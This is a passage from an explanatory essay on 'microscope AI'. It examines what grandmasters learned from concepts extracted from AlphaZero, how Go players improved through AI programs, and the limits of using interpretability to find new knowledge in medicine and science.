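The players might therefore have learned something more general than the concepts. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a strong player would expect the next one to be strange too. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, and also mention that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that players may have overthought some of them. They reply that top players already look for non-obvious ideas all the time. This is plausible, but the first grandmaster solved none of the twelve puzzles at the start, so a hint to expect strange solutions could still have helped.

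A control group would have helped to separate the two explanations. Some grandmasters could have studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves that had no concept in common, then taken the same final test. If they had improved just as much, the vectors would have added nothing. Schut and colleagues describe no such group, which is understandable given how few people are strong enough to take part. Since each grandmaster studied different concepts, the researchers could more easily have ended with a few puzzles for concepts the player hadn't studied and compared the results.

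Early versions of AlphaZero that trained on examples of one concept improved much more than versions that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The study made this comparison only with networks, so there is decent evidence that the vectors pick out useful teaching examples for a network, and weaker evidence that they do so for people.

It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. A person can learn to find moves of a certain kind without being able to say what the moves have in common, and the researchers struggled to say it too. They describe one concept as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies. They also drew a graph connecting the new concepts with familiar ones. It links the concept behind the bishop move to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which narrows the concept down but hardly explains it.

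By Victor's test, the players probably did understand more, because they could apply what they had learned to new positions without the program. But Olah had hoped for knowledge that people could inspect before using it. A grandmaster can risk picking up an idea from examples alone, since a bad one would only lose a game, but a surgeon would want to know what the idea was before using it.

AlphaZero is also an awkward example for the 2019 plan, which relied on predictive models, because it learned by reinforcement learning and chooses moves in order to win. A chess program poses no risk of escaping, but the example supports Gwern's view that people may have the most to learn from systems that learn by acting.

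### What players learned from outputs

What people have learned from models' outputs has changed Go far more than a study of four people could change chess. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, the world's top player, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017 and said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, beat that version 89–11.

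The best go programs are now so much stronger than people that nobody could learn much just from playing against them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Players instead use the programs to study and to review their games, and both amateurs and professionals have noticeably improved.

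*Computers and chess masters* reports that Choi and colleagues found the quality of Go players' individual moves stayed about the same until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off about two points higher in under two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

A natural experiment makes it less likely that something other than the new programs caused the improvement in 2017. Shin and colleagues found no significant improvement among players in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, while players with access did improve significantly. Army life presumably differs from a professional player's life in other ways, such as the time available for practice. Even so, this comparison is stronger than anything in the chess study, because it includes players without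 the programs.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from understanding. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a sharp rise since 2017 in how often human players choose the same move as a program like AlphaGo Zero, and suggests that people may be copying the programs' solutions. Shin and colleagues also found that players made more novel moves, and that novelty was associated with better decisions. Those moves could be creative or copied, since a move taken from a program counts as novel if no human had played it before. To distinguish understanding from copying, a researcher could test whether players notice when a copied move no longer works in a new position.

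Copying can still teach people something. A player who copies a corner sequence a hundred times will probably find out why it works, and she can check her explanation by trying other moves and seeing how the program replies. In the chess study, the players could only look at the continuations the researchers gave them. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero next time. That would probably help, but it would make the method even more like ordinary study with a chess program.

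The one clear use of AlphaZero's internals in the chess study was choosing what to show people. AlphaZero can produce more games than anyone has time to study. People had already picked out patterns in its games by hand, but Schut and colleagues argue that people doing this tend to notice what fits their existing ideas. A method that starts from the network might find lessons they would miss. Its advantage over simply collecting the moves that most surprise grandmasters has not been measured.

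An oracle seems hard to improve on when people can easily check its answers. A Go player can test a move by playing on from it. If a system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, another program can verify every step, and mathematicians can accept the theorem without knowing anything about the system that proved it. They might still want to know how the system found the idea, which the proof may not show. An informal proof is harder to check because someone has to read it and may miss an error in a long argument that looks competent.

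### From chess to proteins and disease

Scientists often need an explanation as well as a correct answer. A program that predicts a protein's structure gives a biologist the shape, but not the reason the protein takes it. Sharkey and colleagues argue that if an AI system outperforms the tools people have designed in some field, it probably represents something about the world that people don't know. They ask what researchers could learn about protein folding from systems that predict structures, or about disease from a system that reads scans better than any radiographer. They present these as opportunities. A system may also do better because it is more consistent than people, or because it combines many weak clues that no one could usefully learn.

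Researchers have already applied concept-based methods to medicine. Schut and colleagues cite work on tissue samples, heart scans and electronic health records. Like the probes in chess, such methods often start with concepts that people supply, so they are better suited to checking a model than to making discoveries.

A claim to have learned something from inside a medical model could mean several things. If researchers find a feature in the hospital's model of kidney failure that responds to high creatinine, they have rediscovered something every kidney specialist knows. If they find the combination of signs that no doctor had thought to look for, they have a hypothesis. It is confirmed when the same pattern comes before kidney failure in patients at other hospitals. To show that treating the pattern helps, they would also need a trial.

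In chess, these stages are close together. AlphaZero plays far better than any human, so agreement with it is a reasonable measure of whether a player is right, and a grandmaster can try a new idea the same evening. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to measure how useful new knowledge is there than at the frontiers of science or medicine.

Their filters also depend on a reliable teacher. An early version of a medical model could learn from the finished one that patients whose blood was tested at night are in danger, because that pattern does help with prediction in that hospital. The concept would pass as teachable, and probably as novel too, since no textbook lists the hour of a blood test as a cause of kidney failure. In chess, false ideas can be caught using the rules of the game and millions of games of self-play, but a fixed set of records offers no such check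 on patterns that come from a hospital's habits. Researchers would have to run experiments to catch those, which is slow.

Outsiders may also be unable to repeat the extraction. AlphaZero is proprietary, and Schut and colleagues couldn't share its code or games. They published all the puzzles from their human experiment, so other grandmasters can judge whether the ideas are new, but withheld each player's solutions to protect the players' privacy. Readers therefore have to rely largely on the researchers' word that the concepts came from inside the network, and most of the researchers worked for the company that owns it. Others could use Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles, to test the method, though not the particular findings. Readers have even more reason for caution when a company announces a medical discovery from its own private model, because the company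 would profit from being believed and a mistake could harm patients.

### A wider meaning of the term

By 2025, "microscope AI" had a broader meaning. Sharkey and colleagues use it as a heading for the goal of extracting hidden knowledge from AI systems. They also list the goals of monitoring AI systems for dangerous reasoning, modifying them, predicting their behaviour, and improving how they train and run. None of these goals is to replace agents, and most of them assume that people will keep deploying AI systems.

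In this wider sense, the chess study counts as microscope AI even though AlphaZero is an agent. A biologist's study of a protein model would also count, even at a company that earns its money from agents. This sense is closer to the essays by Olah (2015) and by Carter and Nielsen (2017), who wanted people to learn from models whatever else the models were for. It also makes success much easier to claim, because one useful discovery is enough, whereas the 2019 plan could succeed only if microscopes gave people a reason not to build agents.

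Safety researchers in the field, meanwhile, have other priorities. The survey by Barez and colleagues is about whether understanding how models work makes them safer. It has sections on monitoring, steering and editing models, but none on learning about the world from what they have learned.
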